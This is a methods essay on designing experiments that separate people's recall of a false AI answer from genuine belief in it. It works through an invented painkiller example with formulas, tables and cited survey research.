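It is better to ask every participant both whether the AI said something and whether it is true, and let the researcher combine the answers. If the researcher only replaced "saw" and "read" with "it is true" and "the AI said it", people would have to choose between options that can both apply. Owen could choose "the AI said it" and Marta "it is true", but Piotr would have nothing to choose. Ruth would have to leave out half of what she thinks. If she picked "the AI said it" because that is the safer claim, the researcher would count her with Owen and miss an induced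 false belief. Adding "both" would help Ruth, but it would bring back the option that Sharma and colleagues' participants seem to have chosen whenever they were unsure.

### Separate questions in a survey of fake news

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) asked about recall and belief separately in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, a survey of about 1,200 American adults shortly after the 2016 presidential election. For each headline, they asked whether people recalled seeing the story reported or discussed before the election, and whether their best guess at the time would have been that it was true. About 15% recalled a typical false headline, and about 8% both recalled and believed it. Treating recall as a sign of belief would have nearly doubled the estimated number of believers.

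Allcott and Gentzkow invented some false headlines for the survey, so nobody could have seen them before. About 14% of people "recalled" these anyway, and about 8% said they had both seen and believed them. These figures are almost as high as those for the stories that had circulated. The invented headlines may have sounded more plausible, so the results don't show that almost nobody saw the circulated ones. But most of the 15% can't safely be attributed to exposure, and the 8% who recalled and believed a circulated story may not have got the belief from reading it.

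In an AI study, the researcher has the advantage of knowing what each participant read. She can still use the same check by asking what the assistant said about taking the painkiller with milk when it said nothing about that. The answers show how readily people attribute things to the assistant.

Two features of the survey are less worth copying. Allcott and Gentzkow had to ask what people had believed some weeks earlier, which they may have misremembered. A researcher who shows people an AI's answer can ask what they believe now. Asking for a "best guess" also groups people like Samir, who leans towards ten minutes but thinks the figure is probably wrong, with people like Ruth. A separate question about confidence would distinguish them.

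### Five items for the painkiller study

The following wordings are invented, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "How fast does the painkiller work?" |
| Instruction | "The assistant's answers may be right or wrong. Please tell us what you think is true, even if it differs from what you read." |
| Truth question | "In your own opinion, how many minutes after someone swallows this painkiller does it start to work?" Then: "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" |
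| Question on how the participant knows | "How do you know this? Tick everything that applies." The options are the assistant's answer, the leaflet, a doctor or pharmacist, someone else, own experience, general knowledge, a guess, and "I don't remember". |
| Attribution question | "How many minutes did the assistant say the painkiller takes to start working?" The options are a number, "It didn't say", and "I don't remember". |

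The ambiguous question sounds like something a friend might ask, doesn't mention the AI, and gives no clue to the study's purpose. But a participant can answer it from memory of the text or from belief, so it can't serve as the measure of belief. It is still worth asking a randomly chosen part of the sample this question instead of the truth question. If 55% of readers answer "ten minutes" to the ambiguous question and 30% to the truth question, the wording alone accounts for about 25 points.

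The words "in your own opinion" in the truth question make it clear to Owen that he isn't taking a reading test. The question also asks him to supply the figure himself. Asking whether the painkiller works in ten minutes would introduce the claim to the control group, and some people might then find it familiar in a later question. An open question doesn't seem to be much less sensitive than a true-or-false one. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to answer correctly about details the summary had left out than about details it had falsified. The odds of a correct answer were 2.35 times as high when people wrote their own answers and 2.39 times as high when they marked statements true or false.

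The truth question has faults too. It can create the belief it measures, if Ruth remembers the figure but doesn't decide whether she believes it until someone asks. People can also give an answer they don't believe, as some of Polczyk's students may have done, so a study also needs tests that don't depend on wording.

Asking participants how they know helps explain their answers. Owen can tick his own experience, Helen her neighbour, and Samir both the assistant and a guess. But people often misremember their sources, so this item is the least trustworthy of the five. Marta may sincerely tick the leaflet, and someone who learned the figure ten minutes ago may tick general knowledge. Researchers can use the answers to describe believers, but they should use the comparison with the control group, not these answers, to decide which beliefs the assistant caused.

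The attribution question shows whether people remembered the claim. If hardly anyone can report it, an absence of false beliefs is weak evidence about how persuasive the assistant was. The control group, who read the assistant's answer about something unrelated, should get the question as well. Their correct reply is "It didn't say", and those who give a number instead are comparable to the people who recalled Allcott and Gentzkow's invented headlines. This item's weakness is that people can infer an answer from what they believe. Marta might have forgotten what the assistant said but believe the right figure is ten minutes, assume the assistant gave the right figure, and so appear to remember its answer.

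The instruction explicitly allows Owen to disagree with the text, but it is also a warning, and warnings can change what people report. According to Polczyk, studies that warned people about errors before the test have had results ranging from complete elimination of the misinformation effect to no change. He suggests that the result depends on whether people noticed what was wrong, because those who did can use the warning to explain the contradiction, while the others don't know which detail to distrust.

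With this instruction, the study measures what people believe after a reminder that the AI makes mistakes. Most readers of AI answers get no such reminder when they use what they have read, so the result may understate the harm. A milder version would leave out the assistant's reliability: "We are interested in your own opinion, whether or not it agrees with anything you have read today." It still makes clear that this isn't a reading test. The researcher should show either version to both groups after they have read the answer, because an earlier warning could change how they read it.

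If people answered the items as intended, the six participants would look like this:

| Participant | Attribution question | Truth question | How they say they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | The assistant |
| Owen | Ten minutes | Forty minutes | Own experience |
| Marta | "I don't remember" | Ten minutes | The leaflet, wrongly |
| Piotr | "I don't remember" | A guess, with very low confidence | A guess |
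| Helen | Ten minutes or "I don't remember" | Ten minutes | Someone else |
| Samir | Ten minutes | Ten minutes, 30% sure | The assistant, and a guess |

Ruth and Owen could have given the same reply to the ambiguous question, but the attribution and truth questions separate them. Those questions can't separate Ruth from Helen, and if Helen has forgotten her neighbour, nothing else in the table can either.

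The order of the questions can change these answers. Asking the attribution question first reminds people of the assistant's figure just before they say what is true. Samir, who might otherwise have admitted that he had no idea, now has a number to give. People who distrust AI may instead move away from the figure, because a reminder that it came from an AI could restore a doubt that no longer affected what they thought, much as reminders of the speaker did in Kelman and Hovland's experiment.

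It is therefore safer to ask the truth question first, then how people know, and the attribution question last, on a separate screen with no way to go back. Some influence remains, because people who have just answered "ten minutes" may be more likely to say the assistant told them so. But an error in the attribution answers matters less than an error in the measure of belief.

Putting the two questions side by side makes the contrast obvious, but it may also change the answers. On Grice's account of conversation, a cooperative speaker doesn't ask the same thing twice. If Ruth sees "What did the assistant say?" directly above "What do you think is true?", she may conclude that the researcher expects two different answers. She could then start to doubt a figure she had believed, or hide that she believes it.

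Any mention of the AI before the truth question has a similar effect, and the direction of that effect will vary with how much people trust AI. Even the instruction in the table mentions the assistant, which is another reason to prefer the milder version. The attribution question has to name the assistant, but participants may still not guess the study's purpose. Sharma and colleagues concealed the purpose of their experiment, and only 12 of the 199 people who finished it indicated that they knew it, although all 199 had taken the source test twice.

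A researcher who isn't sure how much these choices matter can randomize them. If the same share of people answer "ten minutes" to the truth question whether it comes before or after the attribution question, the order probably makes little difference in that study. If the shares differ, the answers given before anyone mentioned the assistant are the better guide to what people believed when they finished reading.

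## How far can the confusion raise or lower an estimate of harm?

Mistaking recall for belief can nearly double an estimate of the harm done by a false AI answer, and some safeguards against that mistake leave most of the harm out of the estimate. A control group doesn't correct either error. The painkiller study below uses invented numbers, and the published research comes from medicine, political science, economics and eyewitness memory, not from studies of AI output.

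### A model with three kinds of reader

In the painkiller experiment, one group reads the assistant's false claim that the painkiller works in ten minutes, and a control group reads an unrelated answer. The researcher then asks everyone how fast the painkiller works. A share *g* of the control group says "ten minutes" anyway. Some of them already believed it, like Helen, and others are guessing.

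Of the people who read the claim, a share *B* believe it because the assistant said so, and all of them answer "ten minutes". Another share, *R*, remember the claim, but it hasn't changed what they think. These people, including Owen, answer "ten minutes" with probability *q*. Everyone else gives that answer at the control group's rate, *g*.

The model assumes that a share *g* of each kind of reader would have said "ten minutes" without the assistant. The table uses *B* = 0.20, *R* = 0.40, *g* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.50.

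| Readers | Share of all readers | Say "ten minutes" after reading the claim | Would have said it anyway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Remember it but are unmoved | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Everyone else | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The assistant gave 18% of readers a false belief, but the researcher measures an effect of 34 percentage points. The other 16 points come from people like Owen. In symbols:

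*measured effect = B + Rq + (1 − B − R)g − g = B(1 − g) + R(q − g)*

*true effect = B(1 − g)*

*error = R(q − g)*

The true effect is the share of readers who accept the claim and would not otherwise have said "ten minutes". The error is the share who remember the claim without changing their belief, multiplied by how much more often they say "ten minutes" than the control group does.

The error is zero when *q* equals *g*. Even if everyone understands the question and answers honestly, a tenth of the unmoved readers should still say "ten minutes", because they would have said it without the assistant. If they all avoid the figure because it came from an AI, *q* is zero, the error is 0.40 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.04, and the measured effect is 0.14, which understates the harm.

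With these numbers, the error can range from −4 points to +36. Confusion about an open question will usually exaggerate the harm, because few people would come up with the false figure by themselves, so the error can't lower the estimate by much.

On a true-or-false question, if half of the control group guesses "true", *g* is 0.50 and the true effect on answers is 10 points. The error can range from −20 to +20 points. If every unmoved reader rejects whatever the AI said, the measured effect is −10 points, and an answer that misled people appears to have made them more accurate.

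The model leaves out people who are unsure, such as Samir, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is right. It also assumes that unmoved readers would be as likely as anyone else to say "ten minutes" without the assistant, but many of them are unmoved because they know the claim is wrong. If no unmoved reader would have said it without the assistant, the error is *R* × *q*, or 20 points instead of 16.

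### Why a control group does not remove the error

Subtracting the control group's answers removes people like Helen from the estimate but not people like Owen, because nobody in the control group has an AI claim to recall. Some people in the control group would have behaved like Owen if they had read the AI's claim, but they answer "forty minutes" because nothing they read suggests another answer.

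Statisticians call this differential measurement error, meaning that the errors in people's answers depend on which group they are in. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (Bulbulia, 2024) describes a hypothetical experiment in which participants read the same claim from either a religious or a scientific authority and rate its credibility. Suppose the authority makes no difference to what they think, but they overstate their trust in the scientist to make a good impression and understate their trust in the religious authority because the researchers seem irreligious. The experiment will find an effect that does not exist, even though the researchers assigned participants at random.

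Similar errors can arise in medicine even when nobody is trying to make an impression. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* describes a simulated trial of iron supplements in which one group's haemoglobin was measured in blood from veins and the other's in blood from capillaries, which is less accurate. When only the treated group had capillary readings and those readings had a systematic error, the estimated effect of the supplements rose from 6.9 to 13.3. Trials of a useless supplement would also have found an effect 48% of the time, a rate researchers normally try to keep to 5%.

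The error can also hide a real effect. According to *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, differences between groups in how accurately people report what they eat can push the estimated benefit of a lifestyle programme above or below the truth. Depending on the type of error, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 0.6% and 89.8% of the time. In the painkiller study, having 10,000 participants instead of 200 would make the estimate of 34 points more precise, but it would still be wrong.

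Changing what the control group reads can increase the overestimate of harm. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the control group that the painkiller takes forty minutes to work. If 8% of the group still believe it works in ten minutes, but half of those treat the question as a reading test and repeat the assistant's answer, only 4% say "ten minutes". The researcher then subtracts 4 percentage points instead of 8, which makes the assistant's false answer look even more harmful.

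### How much confusion would explain away a result?

Bulbulia sees no easy cure for this type of error. One of his suggestions is a sensitivity analysis, which works out how large the error would have to be to account for the whole result. The model makes this simple. Suppose a study reports that 44% of readers and 10% of the control group said "ten minutes", and that 60% of readers could report what the assistant had claimed. If everyone who accepted the claim also remembers it, then *B* + *R* = 0.60, and each value of *q* implies a different true effect:

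| Chance that an unmoved reader says "ten minutes" (*q*) | Accept the claim (*B*) | Remember it but are unmoved (*R*) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The same published figures could reflect 36 points of induced false belief or none. A *q* of 0.67 is plausible for a question that readers could take as a reading test, but hardly for one that asks for their own opinion.

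If only 35% of readers could report the claim, explaining away the whole effect would require a *q* of 1.07, which is impossible. Some of the 34 points would have to be false belief. But this argument fails if people keep believing the claim after forgetting that the AI made it, because the recall figure then doesn't count them.

### What happens to rates and percentages

Economists who study persuasion often divide the effect by the share of people who were open to it. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the proportion of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. If everyone in the treated group receives the message and it never puts anyone off, the rate is

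*persuasion rate = (treated − control) / (1 − control)*

For the painkiller, this is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20, which is *B*. The rate is useful for comparing claims that differ in how many people already believe them. An AI can't newly persuade people who, like Helen, already believe a claim, so a claim that half the population already accepts will have a small average effect even if the AI is very persuasive.

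Dividing by 0.90 does not separate belief from recall, though. With *q* at 0.50, the researcher gets 0.34/0.90 = 0.38, still nearly twice the true rate. The formula's assumption also fails if unmoved readers avoid the AI's figure instead, because some people who would have said "ten minutes" no longer do.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) also describes a backward rate, which is the share of the responses observed after a message that the message caused. In the example, 44% of readers say "ten minutes", so the rate is 0.34/0.44, or 77%. The assistant did cause 77% of these answers, but only 41% of them (0.18/0.44) reflect a false belief that it caused. A paper reporting that "the AI was responsible for 77% of false beliefs" would be confusing answers with beliefs.

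### Using recall as the outcome

Some of the error comes from ambiguous questions, but a researcher could also deliberately measure recall and call it harm. In the example, 60% of readers can report the claim (*B* + *R*), which is more than three times the true effect. Subtracting the control group's rate hardly lowers this figure, because people in that group correctly answer that the assistant said nothing about painkillers.

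Recall is an even worse guide to whether a safeguard works. Suppose that a warning label on the assistant's answer cuts the share who accept the claim from 20% to 5%, and that the 15% it protects still remember the claim. Judged by recall, the label achieved nothing. The result of the ambiguous question is better but still misleading:

| Measure | Without the label | With the label | Apparent reduction |
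|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.18 | 0.045 | 75% |
| Ambiguous question, *q* = 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.265 | 22% |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |

A label might also make people reluctant to repeat what an AI told them without changing what they believe. If *q* falls from 0.50 to zero while *B* stays the same, the measured effect drops from 34 points to 14. The label would then seem to prevent more than half of the harm, even though just as many people hold the false belief. Researchers who compare two labels or two AI systems therefore can't assume that the error will cancel out.

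### Counting only people who name the AI

A cautious researcher might count a false belief only if the participant says it came from the assistant. This rule seems to provide stronger evidence that the AI was responsible. It excludes Helen if she mentions her neighbour, and also Marta, who credits the figure to the leaflet.

If 40% of those who accept the claim have forgotten its source, the researcher counts 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 instead of 0.18. If 90% have forgotten, she counts 0.02. A rate that high is possible, since Metzger and colleagues found that people who had read trivia on websites had almost no memory of whether an AI wrote it.

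This rule can also make harm seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose that everyone who accepted the claim still believes it a month later, but the share who have forgotten where it came from rises from 10% to 60%. The count falls from 0.18 to 0.08, so most of the harm appears to be gone, although people have only forgotten the source of their belief.

### Making people choose between "the AI said it" and "it is true"

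A forced choice between "the AI said it" and "it is true" misses believers who pick the first answer. Suppose half of those who accept the claim choose "the AI said it", as do all the unmoved readers. Readers who neither remember the claim nor think it is true can answer "neither". The share choosing "it is true" is then 0.14, with 0.10 from those who accept the claim and 0.04 from everyone else. Subtracting the control group's 0.10 leaves an estimated effect of 0.04, compared with a true effect of 0.18.

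The estimate is so low partly because some people who were never misled by the assistant also choose "the AI said it". A few of the readers whose belief didn't change already believed the figure before the study. In the control group, such people choose "it is true", but those who read the assistant's answer choose "the AI said it" instead. If three-quarters of those who accept the claim chose "the AI said it", the estimated effect would be −0.01, and a seriously misleading answer would look harmless.

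### Testing people more strictly than daily life does

During a test, people can also reject a false claim that they would have acted on at home. Ruth takes a pill at home and expects relief in ten minutes, but in a study a researcher may warn her that some of what she read was wrong and ask her to think carefully about where each fact came from.

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies in which researchers gave such warnings just before a memory test. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size. They improved accuracy on the details people had been misled about and hardly reduced it on other details. Because people had already read the false details when they were warned, the warnings must have changed how they searched their memories or which answers they gave, rather than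 how carefully they read.

With AI answers, a warning might stop Owen from merely repeating the text, or it might make Ruth doubt a figure she would otherwise have relied on. In the model, the everyday effect is 0.18 throughout:

| What the warning does | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| No warning, *q* = 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Unmoved readers stop reporting the text and say what they think (*q* = 0.10) | 0.18 |
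| Unmoved readers avoid the AI's figure altogether (*q* = 0) | 0.14 |
| Unmoved readers say what they think, and half of those who accept the claim abandon it | 0.09 |

The warning changed no beliefs, but the estimate still fell by nearly half, from 34 points to 18. The reduction alone doesn't show whether the warning made the measurement more accurate or corrected what participants believed. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies, also attributes the misinformation effect to a combination of memory and answering strategy. It puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations and finds that warnings reduce it.

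The exact instruction matters because it may do more than warn. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, the researchers told participants that other people's reports could contain information inconsistent with the event, and told them to answer from their own memory of it. The second part only clarifies what the question is about, as a request for the participant's own opinion would.

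The strictest instructions go much further. In the logic of opposition, a method Blank and Launay describe, the researcher tells people that the text contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Anyone who remembers reading a detail should then avoid it, so only people who have forgotten where they read it still give it as an answer. The method is a clever way to study source memory but would be a poor measure of harm from AI. If 40% of those who accept the claim have forgotten its source, only they (0.08) and the readers with no memory of the claim (0.04) can still say "ten minutes". Subtracting the control group's 0.10 leaves 0.02. That estimate excludes Ruth because the researcher has just told her that her belief is false.

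### Dropping people who fail a recall check

Researchers often exclude participants who didn't pay attention. An obvious way to do this in a study of AI answers is to ask what the assistant said and drop anyone who can't answer. Only the exposed group can fail this check, because the control group never saw the claim.

Suppose everyone understands the truth question and answers it honestly, so there is no other error. The check keeps only the 60% of readers who remember the claim. Those who accept it make up 20% of all readers, and another 4% remember it but say "ten minutes" for their own reasons. Together they are 24% of all readers, or 40% of those kept. Subtracting the control group's 10% gives an effect of 30 points instead of 18.

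Thirty points could instead be the claim's effect on people who take it in, but only if those people resemble the control group in every other way, and they probably don't. Suppose that the assistant convinces nobody, so the true effect is zero, and that the readers who remember its claim are mostly careful people who know about medicines. Without the assistant, 5% of them would say "ten minutes", compared with 17.5% of the readers who forget it, which averages out at the control group's 10%. Excluding the readers who forget would then give an estimated effect of −5 points. If people instead remember the claim because it matches what they already thought, the rates might be 15% and 2.5%, and the estimate would be +5 points, although the true effect is still zero.

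Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting people by something measured after the treatment can undo the comparability created by random assignment. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. In their experiment, they told some participants that Donald Trump had named a judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in her current post by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who saw the judge as close to their own politics, the apparent effect was an increase of 0.257 points, and among the others it was a decrease of 0.460. The information had made her seem more conservative, so different kinds of people felt close to her in the informed and uninformed groups.

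Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. They found that 46.7% selected participants or adjusted results using something the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of the 75 studies dropped or separated participants on that basis.

Giving the control group a check of its own does not necessarily help. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Participants read an article about a possible strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory, then answered an attribution question about what the article had concluded on the effectiveness of nuclear and conventional weapons. For two versions of the article, the failure rates were similar (6.4% and 7.5%), but women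 made up 24.9% of those who failed in one group and 63.7% in the other. Excluding these people would have removed different kinds of participants from each group. In this study, the exclusions made the main finding look weaker than it was.

The safest solution is to keep everyone in the main analysis. Researchers who want to exclude inattentive people can test attention before assigning people to groups, perhaps with a question about a text that everybody reads. They can also estimate the effect on people who took in the claim by dividing the overall effect by the share who did, which gives 0.18/0.60 = 0.30 in the example. Unlike dropping people, this works even if the people who took in the claim differ from the rest. But it assumes that the answer had no effect on anyone who failed the check, which Aronow and colleagues warn may be untrue. Marta, for example, believes the claim because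 of what the assistant said, but would fail a question about what it said.

### What to look for in a paper

The figures in this table come from the invented example, in which the true effect is 0.18.

| Design choice | Direction of error | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question straight after the AI's answer | Usually too high (0.34) | The exact wording, and whether it asks for the participant's own opinion |
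| Ambiguous question, with a control group that read the correct answer | Too high, often by more | What the control group read |
| Participants have reason to avoid the AI's answers | Too low (0.14) | Hints that the study is about gullibility or AI errors |
| Recall used as the outcome | Too high (0.60) | Words such as "retained" or "reported the claim" in the definition of harm |
| Belief counts only if the participant names the AI | Too low if many forget the source (0.12) | A scoring rule that requires the right source, especially after a delay |
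| Forced choice between "the AI said it" and "it is true" | Too low (0.04) | Whether participants could agree with both statements |
| Warning or strict source check just before the test | Can be too low for everyday use (0.09) | The full instructions, and results from people who had no warning |
| Dropping people who fail a recall check | Either direction (0.30) | The number excluded from each group, and results with everyone included |

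## How can a study tell a held belief from a repeated answer?

A researcher can separate beliefs from repeated answers by changing something that should affect one and not the other, such as the delay before the question or the reward for being right. If Ruth believes the painkiller works in ten minutes, she should still say so in an unrelated survey a month later, provided she remembers the figure. Owen, who said "ten minutes" because he thought he was taking a reading test, should stop saying it when the setting no longer resembles a test. Each of these checks leaves some other explanation open, and the evidence for them comes from economics, political science and memory research, not from studies with AI output.

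### Questions about what follows from the claim

Owen can repeat "ten minutes" without thinking about the drug. To prevent this, a researcher can ask about something the assistant never mentioned but that depends on its claim: "A patient has a dental appointment at 3:00. What is the latest he can take the pill if he wants it to be working by then?" Ruth should answer 2:50 and Owen 2:20.

Economists have found that changing one belief can change others. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews studies that give people information and measure what it changes. In one of them, people who received information about inflation also changed their expectations about economic growth. Haaland and colleagues treat this mainly as a complication, because it makes it harder to tell which belief changed someone's behaviour. In a study of AI answers, the same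 effect would help show that people believe an answer, since people who only repeat a number have no reason to change their minds about anything else.

Haaland and colleagues also recommend asking some questions on a different scale from the one used in the information, and some that people answer in words. People's estimates can move towards any number they have just seen, an effect called numerical anchoring, which doesn't affect answers in words. For the painkiller, a researcher could ask whether it works faster or slower than most others.

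However, Owen might still answer 2:50 if he thinks he is supposed to use the assistant's answer, so the appointment question only rules out word-for-word repetition. It works better when it is mixed in with questions about other medicines.

Ruth's caution may also hide her belief. Suppose the assistant persuades 18% of readers to allow ten minutes instead of forty. The average time allowed should then fall by 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 minutes. If half of the persuaded readers allow 25 minutes to be safe, the average falls by only about four minutes. Asking for the *latest* time reduces this problem, but some people will probably leave a margin anyway.

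### Asking again after several weeks

Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) used survey experiments in *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices* to study how people form expectations about inflation. They had to separate genuine learning from spurious learning, in which people give a different answer without having changed their minds. Someone who has just read an inflation figure may give a similar number because it is fresh in her mind, or because she thinks the researcher wants it.

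One way to measure anchoring is to show people an irrelevant number and see how far their answers move, a method Haaland and colleagues credit partly to this study. In the painkiller study, researchers could tell some of the control group that the nearest pharmacy is ten minutes' walk away. If 13% of them say that the drug works in ten minutes, compared with 10% of the rest of the control group, anchoring probably accounts for about three percentage points of the effect.

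Cavallo and colleagues were also among the first to use the other main check, surveying the same people again later. Anchoring is short-lived, so an effect that remains after several weeks is more likely to reflect learning. Most follow-ups in information experiments are one to eight weeks later, although one was after a year. A longer wait is a stricter test of whether the effect lasts, but researchers lose touch with more participants.

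A follow-up is more informative if participants don't connect it with the original study. Haaland and Roth developed a way to disguise theirs. They worked with a market research company whose members regularly receive survey invitations, and the new invitation mentioned only the pay and the expected length. The follow-up had a different consent form and began with background questions, such as age and income. Next came questions on unrelated issues, and then the questions the researchers were interested in.

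In the painkiller example, the second survey could appear to be about household medicines. Owen would then have no reason to think of it as a reading test, or to try to please a researcher whose study he finished a month ago.

The difference between the two surveys is hard to interpret, though. Suppose the effect is 34 points straight after reading and 12 points four weeks later. The 22-point drop may come partly from people like Owen and partly from people who believed the claim but have since forgotten the number or learned the right one. Some of the remaining 12 points may come from people like Samir, who still doubts the assistant's figure but has no other to give.

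Waiting also means leaving a false claim uncorrected. Researchers normally tell participants the truth before they go home, but a correction here would remove the belief they want to measure. Letting people believe something false about a medicine for a month would be hard to justify. A researcher could choose a harmless claim instead, perhaps about how long it takes to walk round a museum, but people may not treat it as they treat medical advice.

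### Paying for correct answers

Supporters of an American president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than his opponents do, even when the question has a correct answer. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, near the end of the Republican Ronald Reagan's second term. Over 80% of strong Republicans said that year that unemployment had improved since 1980, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats.

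Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether the two sides really disagree about such facts. They asked national samples of Americans five factual questions, such as what the unemployment rate was. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed it. A third of them earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Everyone had a time limit to stop them from looking up the answers.

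The payment and the appeal both significantly reduced the gap between the parties. An earlier summary in Washington Monthly put the reduction at about half. Prior and colleagues conclude that many people treat factual questions about the economy as requests for their opinion unless something motivates them otherwise. Owen makes a similar mistake when he treats a question about a drug as a question about a text. The appeal costs nothing, which is encouraging for researchers with little money.

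Payment won't change Owen's answer if he expects the researcher to mark the assistant's figure correct. The researcher therefore has to say what counts as correct, for example, "We will check your answer against the leaflet in the packet." This wording is gentler than warning people that the assistant makes mistakes, although some participants may still suspect a trick.

Paying people for correct answers doesn't separate guesses from beliefs either. Haaland and colleagues explain that a simple reward encourages people to give whichever answer they think most likely. Samir would therefore still say "ten minutes", although he is only 30% sure.

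Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, dealt with guessing by paying people for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents. Samir is 30% sure of his answer and can expect 30 cents from giving it, so he does better to say "don't know". Ruth is 80% sure and can expect 80 cents, so she answers. These payments in effect limit the count to people who are more than 40% confident, although cautious people might prefer the certain 40 cents even when they are surer than that. With small payments of both kinds, Bullock and colleagues found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply and that people often recognised their own ignorance.

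If people change their answers when paid to be accurate, their unpaid answers may still have been sincere. Prior and colleagues point out that people who want to be accurate may search their memories for longer, or distrust a conclusion they would otherwise have jumped to. Ruth might reconsider whether the assistant's statement is enough reason to believe the claim. In that case, the payment would have weakened a real belief instead of exposing a false report.

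Payment may also make little difference to answers about medicines. In the research that Haaland and colleagues review, it had much less effect on other subjects than in politics, where people may enjoy giving the answer that flatters their side. Most of those studies offered small sums, so larger ones might do more. In one study, payment had about the same effect as a prompt to search for the answer on Google. If payment leads a participant to look up the medicine's leaflet, she will give the right answer, but the researcher won't learn what she believed before.

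### Choices that cost something

Researchers can also observe what people do when a mistake would harm them. Haaland and colleagues list studies that gave people information and then tracked their real decisions, such as whether they accepted a job offer, repaid credit card debt or sold their home. Many of these people didn't know they were in an experiment, so they could hardly have been trying to please the researchers.

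Real money is less of a safeguard inside an experiment. Haaland and colleagues presume that it reduces demand effects, but de Quidt and colleagues found that their milder hints had the largest effect in a task with real money.

Haaland and colleagues also suggest measuring how much people will pay for information, which shows how far they trust it without asking them directly. In a hypothetical version of the painkiller study, participants would earn $2 for giving an imaginary patient the pill at the right time before an appointment, according to the leaflet. Before deciding, they could spend money they had already earned to see the leaflet.

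Someone who is sure of the answer gains little from looking. If *p* is the chance that a participant's own answer is right, the look is worth (1 − *p*) × $2 to her:

| Participant | Confidence in own answer | Value of seeing the leaflet | Decision if it costs 50 cents | Time allowed without the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | $0.20 | Doesn't buy | Ten minutes |
| Owen | 95% | $0.10 | Doesn't buy | Forty minutes |
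| Samir | 30% | $1.40 | Buys | Ten minutes |

The purchase separates Samir from the other two, and the timing separates Ruth from Owen. Neither decision would be enough on its own.

People's choices also depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the patient could take the pill an hour early without harm, Ruth might allow an hour just to be safe, and researchers could not infer her belief from her choice. The task therefore has to penalise giving the pill too early as well as too late.

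The money can also make people more careful. At home with a headache, Ruth might rely on the assistant's figure without checking it, but with $2 at stake she might check. So a person who acts on the claim when money is at stake probably believes it, but one who pays to check it might still have relied on it at home.

### Giving the same answer twice

Some answers don't come from any existing belief. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of political science research, many people are widely recognised to construct their survey answers on the spot. Asking the same people twice gives an idea of how many do this. Ruth should say "ten minutes" both times, but Piotr, who is guessing, may say "ten" today and "thirty" next week.

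Suppose a share *s* of readers always say "ten minutes", and everyone else says it with probability *p* each time, as if they were making a fresh guess. Then

*share saying it the first time: F = s + (1 − s) × p*

*share saying it both times: T = s + (1 − s) × p²*

Solving these two equations gives

*p = (F − T) / (1 − F)*

*s = 1 − (1 − F) / (1 − p)*

If 30% of readers say "ten minutes" the first time and 21% say it both times, *p* is about 0.13 and *s* is about 0.20, so roughly a third of the first answers were guesses. If only 9% say it both times, *p* is 0.30 and *s* is zero, so nobody has a stable answer. The researcher should also calculate *s* for the control group and subtract it, because Helen, who already held the false belief, will give the same answer twice too.

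People can repeat an answer without believing it. Owen will say "ten minutes" twice if he treats both questions as reading tests. Other people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Samir may settle on ten minutes every time without thinking it likely. And Ruth may look like a guesser if she reads the leaflet between the two questions and changes her answer.

A cheaper alternative is to ask about the same belief in different ways within one survey. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking for an answer in words, a number, and the likelihood of each of several answers. Comparing the three helps to correct for random slips, but not for errors that push everyone in the same direction. Mistaking the survey for a reading test is an error of that kind, so Owen's three answers could agree perfectly and still only report what the text said.

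### Telling people that everything the source said was wrong

In the opposition method, the researcher tells participants not to report anything the assistant said, because all of it was wrong. Remembering the source then makes people less likely to give the assistant's figure, while finding the figure familiar makes them more likely to give it. If people who read the claim still give the figure more often than the control group, some of them must have forgotten where they read it.

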